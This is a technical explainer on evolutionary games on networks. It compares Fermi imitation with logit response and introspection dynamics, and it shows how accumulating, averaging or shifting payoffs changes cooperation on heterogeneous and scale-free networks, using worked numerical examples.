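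The comparison also doesn't require j's costs to be known separately from its payoff. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, allow the benefit a cooperator provides and its cost of cooperating to differ from node to node. If cooperating cost j 2 per link instead of 1, j's payoff would be 12 − 10 = 2 and i would copy j with probability 0.269, even if i's own cost were still 1. McAvoy and Hauert showed that, on large regular networks under weak selection, the donation game develops approximately as if every node had the average benefit and the average cost, wherever the high-cost nodes are. This averaging fails under stronger selection. They simulated a snowdrift game with two cost levels on a network of 500 nodes with three neighbours each. The results already departed from the theory at β = 0.1, and by β = 0.5 the mixed population no longer behaved like an average of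 the two single-cost populations.

Szabó and Tőke noted that players need less intelligence in their model than in Nowak and May's earlier lattice model, in which each player surveyed its whole neighbourhood and adopted the most successful strategy. They also remarked that the decision ignores how the switch will change total payoffs. The formula uses payoffs from the previous round, and new ones are calculated only after a node has changed its strategy. The probability of 0.982 therefore does not depend on what i would earn as a cooperator.

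The switch also changes what the neighbours earn. If i copies j, it starts giving up some of its own payoff to benefit each neighbour, so j's payoff rises from 7 to 10 and the defector on i's other side gains 3. When j compares itself with i, it copies i with a probability of 0.018. If it did, i's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 and each of j's four cooperating neighbours would lose 3. Pacheco and colleagues describe the same asymmetry around hubs, where a successful cooperator earns more as its neighbours copy it, while a successful defector gradually loses the cooperators it was exploiting.

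A simulation must therefore update payoffs after every switch, but only for the node that switched and its neighbours. In the example, this means three payoffs if i switches and six if j does. The copying probabilities can change for nodes up to two steps away, including nodes whose own payoff has stayed the same.

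## Choosing the difference: a neighbour's payoff or one's own gain from switching

In the worked example, the defector i earns 3 and copies the cooperator j, which earns 7, with probability 0.982 at β = 1. Switching lowers i's payoff from 3 to 1, because i still receives 3 from j but now loses 1 for each of its two neighbours. The difference between i's and j's payoffs does not reflect this loss.

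A modeller can instead apply the Fermi function to the gain from switching, g_i, which is what node i would earn with the other strategy minus what it earns now, with its neighbours' strategies held fixed. The gain and the payoff difference are almost equal in a well-mixed population, but on a network they can differ in size and even in sign.

### The gain from switching

Suppose a defector i has n_C cooperating and n_D defecting neighbours. With accumulated payoffs, it now earns n_C T + n_D P and would earn n_C R + n_D S as a cooperator. Its gain is therefore

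g_i = n_C(R − T) + n_D(S − P)

For a cooperator that considers defecting, the gain is the same expression with the opposite sign.

In the donation game, R − T and S − P both equal −c, so a defector's gain from cooperating is −c k_i whatever its neighbours do. The benefit b does not affect this gain, because a node receives the same donations whether or not it donates. In the example, i's gain from cooperating is −2. The cooperator j has five links, so its gain from defecting is 5.

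In other games the gain depends on the neighbours' strategies. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* gives a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A defector's gain from switching is −2n_C − n_D, so it always loses by switching, and loses twice as much per cooperating neighbour as per defecting neighbour. In a snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, the gain is n_D − n_C, so switching to cooperation raises its payoff when most neighbours defect. In the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, the gain is n_C − n_D, so switching raises its payoff when most neighbours cooperate.

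Writing x for the share of cooperators among i's neighbours separates the effect of degree from the effect of the mix:

g_i = k_i × (x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P))

The sign of the gain depends only on x, but its size also depends on the degree k_i. For example, two defectors in the snowdrift game might each have two defecting neighbours for every cooperating one, but one has three neighbours in total and the other has 30. The first would gain 1 by switching to cooperation, and the second would gain 10. At β = 1, the Fermi function gives them switching probabilities of 0.731 and 0.99995, respectively.

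### What the role model's position adds

Let π_i′ be the payoff node i would have after switching to j's strategy. Adding and subtracting π_i′ splits the payoff difference into two parts:

π_j − π_i = g_i + (π_j − π_i′)

The term in brackets is the role model's advantage of position, meaning how much more j earns than i would with the same strategy. In the example, π_i′ is 1, so the advantage is 7 − 1 = 6 and the difference splits as 4 = −2 + 6. The advantage comes from j's four cooperating neighbours, which i cannot acquire by copying j's strategy.

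For a defector i and a cooperator j in the donation game, the advantage of position is

b(n_j − n_i) − c(k_j − k_i)

where n_i and n_j are the numbers of cooperating neighbours, as before. The example gives 3 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 6. The next table again turns j's other four neighbours into defectors one at a time, with β = 1.

| Cooperators among j's other four neighbours | Payoff difference | i's gain from switching | j's advantage of position | Fermi function of the payoff difference | Fermi function of the gain |
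|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 1 | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0.007 | 0.119 |
| 0 | −8 | −2 | −6 | 0.000 | 0.119 |

Cooperating would cost i 2 in every row, so all the movement in the payoff difference comes from j's position.

In the row with two cooperators, the advantage of position is zero by coincidence, because j has one more cooperating neighbour than i, which adds 3, and three more links, which subtract 3. For any payoffs, the advantage is zero if the role model and the focal node have the same number of cooperating neighbours and the same number of defecting neighbours. A well-mixed population comes close to this, since each count differs by only one between the two nodes.

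The split also explains why a well-placed cooperator keeps cooperating under imitation. In the example, j earns 7 and would earn 12 by defecting. The Fermi function of that gain of 5 is 0.993. Under imitation, however, j compares its payoff of 7 with the 3 that the defector i earns, so it copies i with probability only 0.018.

Ding, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Asymmetric Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on BA Scale-Free Network*, address a related problem in a model where each player's payoffs are multiplied by its wealth, a number between 0 and 10. They argue that a poor player should not readily copy a rich one, because the same strategy would do little for the poor player's payoff. To make such copying less likely, they raised the noise K from 1 to 8. If the rich player has an average payoff of 24 and the poor one has 3, this lowers the copying probability from almost 1 to 0.93. The added noise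 weakens the effect of every payoff difference, but the copying probability still depends on the other player's wealth.

### Logit response

Under logit response, the revising node considers its own two options and copies nobody. Let π_i(C) and π_i(D) be the payoffs node i would earn by cooperating and by defecting against its neighbours' present strategies. It then cooperates with probability

exp(βπ_i(C)) / (exp(βπ_i(C)) + exp(βπ_i(D)))

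Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βπ_i(C)) turns this into the Fermi function of π_i(C) − π_i(D). Defectors and cooperators therefore both switch with probability f(g_i), where g_i is the node's own gain from switching. After a revision, the defector in the example cooperates with probability 0.119.

This is the response rule from Blume's 1993 lattice model. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) treats it as a randomised best response and notes that it coincides with Glauber dynamics at temperature 1/β when the game has a potential, a function introduced below. Biologists use a closely related rule called introspection dynamics, which Foster and colleagues credit to Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022). Under that rule, a player compares its payoff with what it would have earned from one randomly chosen alternative strategy. With two strategies there is only one alternative,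 so the two rules are identical.

Introspection and logit response differ when there are more than two strategies. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) applies introspection to a game in which each player chooses from a range of numbers. The player draws one other number and either adopts it or keeps its current one, whereas under logit response it would weigh all the numbers at once. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) uses introspection for short-run learning and lets the players' values of β evolve in the long run.

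Logit response can bring back a strategy that nobody uses, which imitation cannot do. If every node defects in the donation game above, a node with two neighbours still starts cooperating in 11.9% of its revisions at β = 1. On a network, imitation also prevents a node from adopting a strategy that none of its neighbours uses, even if the strategy is common elsewhere. Suppose a cooperator in the snowdrift game has four cooperating neighbours. It would gain 4 by defecting and does so with probability 0.982 under logit response. Under imitation the probability is zero, even if half of the nodes elsewhere defect, because it has no defecting neighbour to copy.

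The two rules therefore require different measurements. Without mutation, imitation on a finite connected network ends in a uniform population, so the natural result to report is a fixation probability. Logit response never settles in one state, so the natural result is a stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state.

For the donation game this distribution is simple, because every time node i revises, it cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(βck_i)), whatever it did before and whatever its neighbours are doing. Once all nodes have revised, each cooperates with its own probability, independently of the others. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* proves this for all games with equal gains from switching, even when players differ in β or sometimes choose at random.

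When nodes decide by their own gain from switching, hubs cooperate least, the reverse of what imitation often produces. At β = 1 and c = 1, a node with two links cooperates 11.9% of the time, a node with five links 0.7%, and a node with ten links 0.005%. Raising the benefit b from 3 to 300 changes none of these figures. Each link affects a node's choice only by adding to the cost of cooperating, so clusters of cooperators have no advantage.

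### A potential for the whole network

Each node's gain is the change in its own payoff, but for any game with two strategies, changes in a single function give the gains of all nodes. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, call this function a potential. It is a function Φ of the whole state, and whenever one player switches, Φ changes by exactly that player's gain.

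To construct it, give every link a value that depends on the strategies at its two ends. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* uses

V(C, C) = R − T

V(D, D) = P − S

V(C, D) = V(D, C) = 0

and lets Φ be the sum of these values over all links. If a defector i starts to cooperate, each link to a cooperator changes from 0 to R − T. Each link to a defector changes from P − S to 0, a change of S − P. All other links keep their values. The total change is n_C(R − T) + n_D(S − P), which is g_i.

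With this function, the stationary distribution of logit response follows in a few lines. Let s be a state in which i defects, and let s′ be the same state except that i cooperates. Each revision goes to one of the N nodes at random, so the population moves from s to s′ with probability f(g_i)/N and from s′ to s with probability f(−g_i)/N. The ratio of the two is exp(βg_i), because the odds f/(1 − f) of the Fermi function are an exponential. Since g_i = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

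exp(βΦ(s)) × f(g_i)/N = exp(βΦ(s′)) × f(−g_i)/N

If each state has a probability proportional to exp(βΦ), then by the equation, the flow from s to s′ equals the flow from s′ to s, which is called detailed balance. Because this holds for every pair of states that differ at one node, the probabilities do not change over time. Only one distribution stays constant in this way, because logit response can lead from any state to any other. Szabó and Borsos credit Blume with discovering that potential games settle into this distribution, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution.

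For example, three nodes in a row might play the stag hunt with payoffs R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2. V(C, C) and V(D, D) are then both 1, so Φ is the number of links whose two ends play the same strategy. Φ is 2 in the two uniform states, 1 in four states and 0 in the other two. At β = 1, the probability is e²/(2e² + 4e + 2) ≈ 0.267 for each state with Φ = 2, about 0.098 for each with Φ = 1, and about 0.036 for each with Φ = 0.

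As β grows, the population spends almost all its time where Φ is highest, but players may earn more in other states. In the donation game, Φ peaks when everyone defects and earns nothing. In the stag hunt, lowering S from 1 to 0 raises V(D, D) to 2 and leaves V(C, C) at 1. Under strong selection, everyone then hunts hare in the long run and earns 2 per link, although they would earn 4 by hunting stag together.

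The long run can be very long. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, note that in coordination games on networks the time to approach the stationary distribution can grow exponentially with β. They also show that the formula needs one revision at a time. If both players in their symmetric two-player coordination game revise simultaneously, all four states become equally likely in the long run, however large β is. (Auletta and colleagues define Φ with the opposite sign, like an energy, so their formula contains exp(−βΦ).)

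### Why averaging breaks the potential

Dividing each node's payoff by its degree k_i also divides its gain from switching by k_i, which is equivalent to giving node i its own selection strength β/k_i. The potential still applies on a regular network, with β replaced by β/k for every node, but it usually doesn't on a heterogeneous network.

Szabó and Borsos cite a theorem by Monderer and Shapley under which a game has a potential if and only if the gains of the switching players add up to zero around every loop of four switches. Suppose node i has two neighbours, its neighbour j has five, and they play the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2. All other nodes keep their strategies, so their contributions cancel around the loop and only the link between i and j affects the sum.

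| Switch | Change on the shared link, accumulated | Change on the shared link, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| i starts to cooperate while j defects | −1 | −1/2 |
| j starts to cooperate while i cooperates | 1 | 1/5 |
| i goes back to defecting while j cooperates | −1 | −1/2 |
| j goes back to defecting while i defects | 1 | 1/5 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.6 |

With averaged payoffs and β = 1, the population is exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.55 times as likely to go round this loop in the order shown as in the opposite order. Detailed balance would require the two orders to be equally likely. For any two-strategy game, the sum around the loop is

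(R − S − T + P) × (1/k_j − 1/k_i)

It vanishes if i and j have the same degree, or if R − S − T + P is zero. The second condition, equal gains from switching, means that a node's gain from switching does not depend on its neighbours' strategies. The donation game meets this condition, and with averaged payoffs every node cooperates with the same probability, 1/(1 + exp(βc)), which is 0.269 at β = 1 and c = 1.

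Without a potential, logit response still has exactly one stationary distribution, but there is no short formula for it. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) uses a general theorem that expresses the distribution through directed trees connecting all the states. The number of states doubles with every added node, so in practice researchers simulate the process instead. However, averaging preserves the sign of every gain, so any switch that raises a node's averaged payoff still raises the Φ calculated from accumulated payoffs.

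### Strong selection and best response

A player's best response is the strategy that earns it the most against the others' current strategies. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) use Fermi imitation to model whether AI researchers in a well-mixed population of 100 follow ethical guidelines. They state in a footnote that their process becomes best response when selection strength is infinite.

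On any network, logit response becomes best response as β grows, because f(g_i) approaches 1 if the gain is positive and 0 if it is negative. Imitation depends on the payoff difference instead, so in the same limit the focal node copies any role model that earns more, even if the copied strategy will earn the focal node less than its current one.

| Selection strength | i copies j (payoff difference 4) | i switches by logit response (gain −2) |
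|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.450 |
| β = 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| β = 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In the worked example, the best response is to keep defecting. Stronger selection makes this choice more likely under logit response and less likely under imitation, so at β = 10 the two rules produce nearly opposite behaviour.

The failure can also occur when every node has the same degree. Suppose each node has four neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. A defector has one cooperating neighbour, whose other three neighbours all cooperate. The defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. If the defector picks this cooperator as its role model, it will almost certainly switch to cooperation under strong selection, and its payoff will fall from 3 to 3 − 4 = −1.

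LaCroix and Mohseni's statement is a fair approximation in the setting they had in mind. They average payoffs over randomly formed groups, so cooperators and defectors face nearly the same mix of companions, and a player would usually gain by switching to the strategy that earns more. Even there, a player can switch to the better strategy only if it draws a role model who uses it.

### A ceiling on cooperation under copying

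Players can be in unequal positions even without a network. Foster and colleagues study a well-mixed group in which players may differ in their payoffs, for instance because they contribute different amounts. They consider rules that use only current payoffs, favour strategies whose users earn more, and have no built-in preference for either strategy. Fermi imitation and the Moran process are both such rules.

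Their theorem that cooperators make up at most half of the population in the long run applies when every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed state. It also requires that mutations favour neither strategy and that, when all payoffs are equal, a state with more cooperators does not lead to one with fewer.

The proof compares the actual process with a neutral one in which everyone earns the same. In any mixed state, setting all payoffs to that of the lowest-earning defector raises every cooperator's payoff and no defector's, so gaining a cooperator becomes more likely and losing one less likely. The neutral process therefore favours cooperation at least as much as the actual process at every step. Because cooperation and defection are interchangeable in the neutral process, its long-run average share of cooperators is exactly one half.

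To rule out that a temporary shortage of cooperators could later turn into a surplus, Foster and colleagues run the actual and neutral processes side by side on linked random draws. If everyone who cooperates in the actual process at the start also cooperates in the neutral one, they can match the draws so that this remains true after every step. The actual process therefore never has more cooperators than the neutral one, and its average cannot exceed one half.

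Comparing payoffs with a neighbour can hold back cooperation even in the public goods game with r above N, where each player would earn more by contributing, whatever the others do. With r = 12 and N = 8, as before, a defector would gain 0.5 by contributing 1. If it compares itself with a cooperator that contributes 3, both receive the same share of the pool, so the cooperator earns 3 less. At β = 1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.047, but would contribute with probability 0.622 if it considered its own gain. The multiplier r cancels out of the payoff difference, so raising it further does not increase cooperation under Fermi imitation.

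Introspection dynamics responds to r. With a contribution α_i, selection strength β and a probability μ of mutating to each strategy, player i cooperates in the long run with probability

p_i = (1 − 2μ)/(1 + exp(−βα_i(r/N − 1))) + μ

The probability that a player contributes exceeds one half when r exceeds N, for any positive β and any μ below one half. With r = 12, N = 8, β = 1 and μ = 0.05, a player that can contribute 1 does so 61% of the time, and one that can contribute 3 does so 79% of the time.

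Foster and colleagues checked both results by calculating the long-run average for groups of two to eight players, with 28,000 parameter settings for each of these two rules. Under Fermi imitation, the average never exceeded one half. Under introspection, it exceeded one half in 90% of the settings with r above N and in none with r below N. The formula explains the remaining 10%, since the average is exactly one half at β = 0. Simulations with 100 players showed the same pattern. Under aspiration dynamics, in which players compare their payoff with a target, the average also rose above one half, though only slightly in the large groups.

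A rule based on one's own prospects therefore helps cooperation only where cooperating raises the cooperator's own payoff. When r is below N, it keeps cooperation below one half, as logit response does in the donation game on every network. Foster and colleagues found that in groups mixing introspective players with players who follow the Moran process, the introspective players can raise cooperation above one half when r exceeds N and suppress it when r is below N.

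The ceiling does not apply to imitation on networks, because the condition on payoffs fails there. Cooperators with many cooperating neighbours, such as j in the worked example, can earn more than defectors. A defector that copies such a cooperator takes on its strategy but does not gain its neighbours, so the switch lowers the defector's own payoff. Imitation can therefore sustain cooperation on a network by leading individual nodes to act against their immediate interest.

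### The case for each rule

Imitation requires little information, since a node can copy a neighbour without knowing the rules of the game or how its other neighbours behaved. Under logit response, a node must know what each strategy would earn against its neighbours' present strategies, but it doesn't need to know anyone else's payoff. Szabó and Fáth consider best response more demanding than imitation and doubt that its assumptions are realistic in complicated situations.

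Whether a neighbour's payoff or one's own gain from switching is easier to learn depends on the setting. A farmer may see a neighbour's harvest without knowing what the same crop would yield on the farmer's own land. A company may know its own costs and its customers' choices but not its competitors' profits. In *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences*, Mazzoli and Sánchez (2017) could not apply imitation in their incomplete-information scenario, in which players knew how many neighbours they had but had to infer how those neighbours might act.

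Imitation is also the natural choice when strategies are inherited, because offspring do not weigh up the alternative. For people, copying can be sensible when they cannot work out the payoffs themselves. A neighbour's success is then useful evidence, provided that it comes from the neighbour's strategy and not from its position in the network.

The main argument for logit response is that a node is more likely than not to switch only if the switch would raise its own payoff. The rule therefore suits players who know their own circumstances, especially if those circumstances differ from player to player. Szabó and Fáth add that the noise can represent mistakes, small private influences on payoffs that the modeller does not see, or the cost of gathering perfect information.

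However, the gain, like the payoff difference, does not account for how the neighbours might react. In the worked example, i's payoff drops from 3 to 1 when it begins to cooperate. If its defecting neighbour then also began to cooperate, i would receive 6 and give up 2, for a payoff of 4, which is more than it had at the start.

The choice of rule also changes how much hubs matter. Mazzoli and Sánchez simulated coordination games in which players differ in the action they prefer. Under best response, a scale-free network behaved much like a random network, and they suggest this is because a hub counts as just one neighbour when another node makes its decision. Under imitation, a hub's accumulated payoff can make it by far the neighbour most likely to be copied.

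Some models combine the two rules. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025) joins introspection to social learning in populations whose members hold different sets of strategies. When three such sets competed, weak introspection led mostly to players who could defect or abstain, and strong introspection to players who could cooperate or abstain. Determining which rule or mixture describes people requires experiments.

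### Recognising the rule in a paper

The term "Fermi rule" usually means imitation, but a model's definition is a more reliable guide than the name to which payoff difference it uses. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) mixes players who copy others with players who use logit response, and weights both kinds of decision by what it calls the Fermi–Dirac distribution. *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) also links the logit rule to that distribution. It describes a player who considers what changing strategy would bring, even if no neighbour uses the other strategy.

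| Feature | Fermi imitation | Logit response |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in the exponent | Two nodes' payoffs in the present state | One node's payoffs before and after its own switch |
| Role model | A neighbour, usually chosen at random | None |
| Uniform population without mutation | Stays uniform | Can change again |
| Other common names | Pairwise comparison, Fermi process | Log-linear rule, Glauber dynamics, myopic best response |

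The two rules are easy to confuse because authors often write both with two payoffs and distinguish the payoffs only by a bar or a prime. In the Traveler's Dilemma model, the exponent contains π̄ − π, where π̄ is what the same player would have earned with another action, although the expression looks like a comparison between two players. The order of the payoffs also varies. Foster and colleagues subtract the alternative payoff from the present one and use a function that falls as this difference grows, which gives the same probabilities as the form used here.

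## Totalling payoffs and setting the selection strength when degrees differ

In the worked example, the cooperator j earns a total of 7 from five links and the defector i earns 3 from two. Averaging over links gives j 7/5 = 1.4 and i 3/2 = 1.5. The payoff difference (j minus i) falls from 4 to −0.1, and at β = 1 the probability that i copies j falls from 0.982 to 0.475.

On a regular network, as in a well-mixed population, the choice between totals and averages only rescales the selection strength β. If every node has k neighbours, totals with β give the same process as averages with kβ. For example, *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* divides payoffs by a common degree k inside the Fermi function, which is equivalent to using totals with β/k. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous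 Structures* that modellers often used totals and averages interchangeably because they worked mainly with lattices.

When degrees differ, no value of β makes totalling payoffs equivalent to averaging them. Changing β rescales all payoff differences without changing their signs, whereas averaging has turned a difference of 4 into −0.1.

### What averaging changes

In the donation game, the averaged payoff difference between a defector i and a neighbouring cooperator j is

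b(n_j/k_j − n_i/k_i) − c

The comparison now depends on the share of neighbours who cooperate, not on their number. j has the higher average payoff only if its share exceeds i's by more than c/b, which is one third here. The shares are 4/5 and 1/2, so j falls just short. If j had ten neighbours, eight of them cooperators, its total would double to 14 but its average would still be 1.4.

Averaging also gives some poorly connected defectors a higher payoff than any cooperator can reach. A defector whose only neighbour cooperates averages 3, while a cooperator averages at most b − c = 2. With totals, j's 7 would exceed such a defector's 3. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, list vulnerability to defectors with a single link among the drawbacks of averaging.

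According to Maciejewski and colleagues, everyone plays the same game at different rates when payoffs are accumulated, but the game itself depends on a node's position when payoffs are averaged. Suppose that i has two links, j has five, and a donation costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 3. With averaging, a donation from i to j lowers i's payoff by 1/2 and raises j's by 3/5, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.2. A donation from j to i lowers j's payoff by 1/5 and raises i's by 3/2, a ratio of 7.5. With totals, both ratios are 3. If a node with one link donates to a hub with ten, averaging lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the hub's by only 0.3. The benefit is then smaller than the cost, so the interaction is no longer a donation game.

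"Payoff per interaction" can also mean two different things. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026), in which players interact on two layers of links, uses both. Its formula pools the payoffs and interactions of everyone with the same strategy, but its simulations divide each individual's payoff by that individual's own number of interactions. Suppose one cooperator earns 7 on five links and another earns −1 on one link. Pooling gives (7 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 1, while the mean of the two individual averages is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2.

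### Adding a constant to every payoff

Adding the same constant κ to R, S, T and P changes nothing in a well-mixed population. On a network, however, a node with k_i links gains κk_i in total, so the accumulated difference becomes

(π_j + κk_j) − (π_i + κk_i) = π_j − π_i + κ(k_j − k_i)

Adding a constant κ to every payoff in the game raises node i's accumulated payoff by κk_i, which multiplies the odds that i copies j by exp(βκ(k_j − k_i)). This favours the better-connected node if κ is positive and the other node if κ is negative. Averaged payoffs all rise by κ, so their differences stay the same. Logit response is unaffected even with accumulated payoffs, because node i has the same number of links before and after it switches strategy, so its gain from switching does not change.

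If maintaining a link costs each of its two players h, whatever they do, then κ = −h. In the worked example, the accumulated difference becomes 4 − 3h, so i and j earn the same when h = 4/3, and i earns more when h is higher. The table uses β = 1.

| Constant κ | Accumulated difference | Copying probability, accumulated | Copying probability, averaged | Switching probability, logit response with totals |
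|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.475 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.475 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.475 | 0.119 |
| −4/3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.119 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.475 | 0.119 |

Harmless-looking conventions can introduce such a constant. For example, adding 2 to every payoff in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 gives the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2. In the example where j has five links and i has two, the donation game gives j a total of 3 and i a total of 2. Adding 2 to each payoff changes these totals to 13 and 6. At β = 1, this raises the probability that i copies j from 0.731 to 0.999.

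For the same reason, the common choice of R = 1 and P = 0 loses generality when payoffs are totalled. Adding a constant κ to every payoff multiplies the term exp(βπ_i) in the Fermi rule by exp(βκk_i), which cancels only between nodes of equal degree. Maciejewski and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that a constant only changes everyone's baseline fitness, but this is correct only for averages. With R = 1 and P = 0, hubs earn more than other nodes when everyone cooperates but not when everyone defects. If R were zero and P negative, hubs would earn less than other nodes when everyone defects.

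With Fermi imitation on a regular network, two payoffs and β are enough to describe a two-strategy game, because the other two payoffs only set the zero and the unit. On a heterogeneous network with accumulated payoffs, the position of zero also matters, so a complete survey would need an additional parameter. Roca and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the invariance fails on heterogeneous networks, but their maps of cooperation on scale-free networks all use R = 1 and P = 0.

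Luthi and colleagues simulated the snowdrift game on networks of 4,900 nodes with four neighbours on average, running each setting 50 times. They compared three versions of the game whose payoffs differed by a constant of 1. In the standard version, with R = 1 and P = 0, scale-free networks supported cooperation well. When 1 was subtracted from every payoff, they supported less cooperation than grids. When 1 was added, they supported hardly more than random networks, and the results varied widely between runs. The results probably varied because, with a large enough constant, a hub earns more than its neighbours whatever it plays, so the strategies that hubs happen to start with determine the outcome.

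### A total that ignores the constant

To remove the dependence on κ without giving up totals, Luthi and colleagues subtract a reference payoff from each link before adding up. The reference, π_γ, is the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself in a single game, whatever the partner does. It is P in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where defecting guarantees at least P, and S in the snowdrift game, where cooperating guarantees at least S. If π_im is what node i earns on its link to neighbour m, the corrected payoff is

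π̃_i = Σ_m (π_im − π_γ)

Adding κ to every entry raises both π_im and π_γ by κ, so κ cancels on every link. For the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, the reference is 2. Subtracting it once per link changes the totals of 13 and 6 to 13 − 10 = 3 and 6 − 4 = 2, the same as in the donation game. A well-connected node can still earn or lose far more than others.

In the simulations by Luthi and colleagues, the results for the three versions of the snowdrift game then agreed within sampling error. In the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, the corrected payoffs produced less cooperation than ordinary totals but more than averaged payoffs.

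The correction also removes costs that players actually incur. With a cost of h = 2 per link in the worked example, i earns more than j, but the corrected difference is still 4. Invariance alone does not determine the reference. Subtracting P in every game would ensure invariance equally well, but in the snowdrift game it would change the difference between two nodes by (S − P)(k_j − k_i). The scheme therefore suits payoffs whose zero is arbitrary, such as those that only express a ranking. When payoffs represent money, energy or offspring, zero has a meaning, and a modeller should keep it.

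### Simulations on scale-free networks

Interest in hubs grew after Santos and Pacheco (2005) simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on Barabási–Albert networks in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*. These scale-free networks grow one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. According to the summary in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, cooperation dominated in both games throughout the range of parameters Santos and Pacheco tried. Their prisoner's dilemma had the borderline payoffs R = 1, P = S = 0 and T above 1, so a defecting neighbour did not reduce a cooperator's total payoff. Players added up their payoffs and all revised their strategies at the same time.

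The copying rule was not the Fermi function. Luthi and colleagues give it as

(π_j − π_i) / (M × max(k_i, k_j)) if π_j > π_i, and 0 otherwise

where M is the largest payoff in a single game minus the smallest. In the worked example M is 3 − (−1) = 4, so under this proportional rule i copies j with probability 4/(4 × 5) = 0.2, compared with 0.982 under the Fermi function at β = 1.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved gradually from totals to averages. They gave each node the payoff

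απ_i + (1 − α)π_i/k_i

so that α = 1 means accumulated and α = 0 averaged payoffs. Their Barabási–Albert networks had 5,000 to 50,000 nodes with four neighbours on average, and their game had R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation b between 1 and 2. They used a proportional rule as well, and averaged over 10 to 30 networks.

With accumulated payoffs, cooperators formed the majority at every b. Their share declined steadily as α fell, and with fully averaged payoffs they almost died out above b = 1.2, much as they do on regular networks. Hubs stayed cooperative longer than other nodes. At b = 1.5, they remained mostly cooperative until α was almost zero, by which point cooperators had become much rarer elsewhere.

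In the worked example, the mixed difference is 4α − 0.1(1 − α), so the totals need a weight α of only about 0.024 before it turns positive. Szolnoki and colleagues found that for every α above zero, strategies spread mainly from nodes with many links to nodes with few. At α = 0 the flow reversed, and only nodes with few links passed on their strategies. When α was close to zero, cooperators kept losing the hubs to defectors and winning them back, which left them too little time to spread cooperation from there.

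Antonioni and Tomassini reached a similar conclusion for a wider set of games, again with proportional copying. Across prisoner's dilemmas with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0, cooperators made up an average of about 14% of the population on Barabási–Albert networks when payoffs accumulated, but disappeared when payoffs were averaged. Santos and Pacheco's result doesn't represent this whole range, since their payoffs lie along its edge at S = 0, where conditions are safest for cooperators.

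#### Costs per link

Participation costs can eliminate the advantage of hubs even when payoffs are not averaged. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracted a cost h per link from every payoff in the same borderline prisoner's dilemma. He compared Barabási–Albert networks with random networks in which every node had eight neighbours. Both had 5,000 nodes and the same average degree, and half of the players cooperated at the start. Players accumulated payoffs and updated their strategies simultaneously for 5,000 generations, using the proportional rule of Santos and Pacheco.

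Varying h had no effect on the regular networks. On the scale-free networks, the behaviour changed at about h = 0.24 and again, more gradually, near h = 2.

- **Below 0.24**, payoffs rose with degree. Hubs spread their strategies to their neighbours, and heterogeneity favoured cooperation.
- **Between 0.24 and 2**, payoffs fell with degree, and hubs changed strategy more often than other nodes. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators than regular ones only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only for T up to 1.1. At h = 1 the advantage was gone.
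- **Above 2**, poorly connected players earned more than hubs whatever they played, because they had fewer links to pay for. Many kept their initial strategies for over 300,000 generations, so the share of cooperators after 5,000 generations was still close to the initial half.

The apparent advantage of scale-free networks in the last case is an artefact of stopping too early. Masuda expected the cooperators to decline eventually.

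Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2024), in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, studied players who copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood, with an error rate of one in a thousand. They found that cooperation fell suddenly as the cost per link rose. On Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 nodes with T = 1.5, almost everyone cooperated until the cost reached about 0.46. At that cost the population alternated between near-universal cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and above it only the mixture remained.

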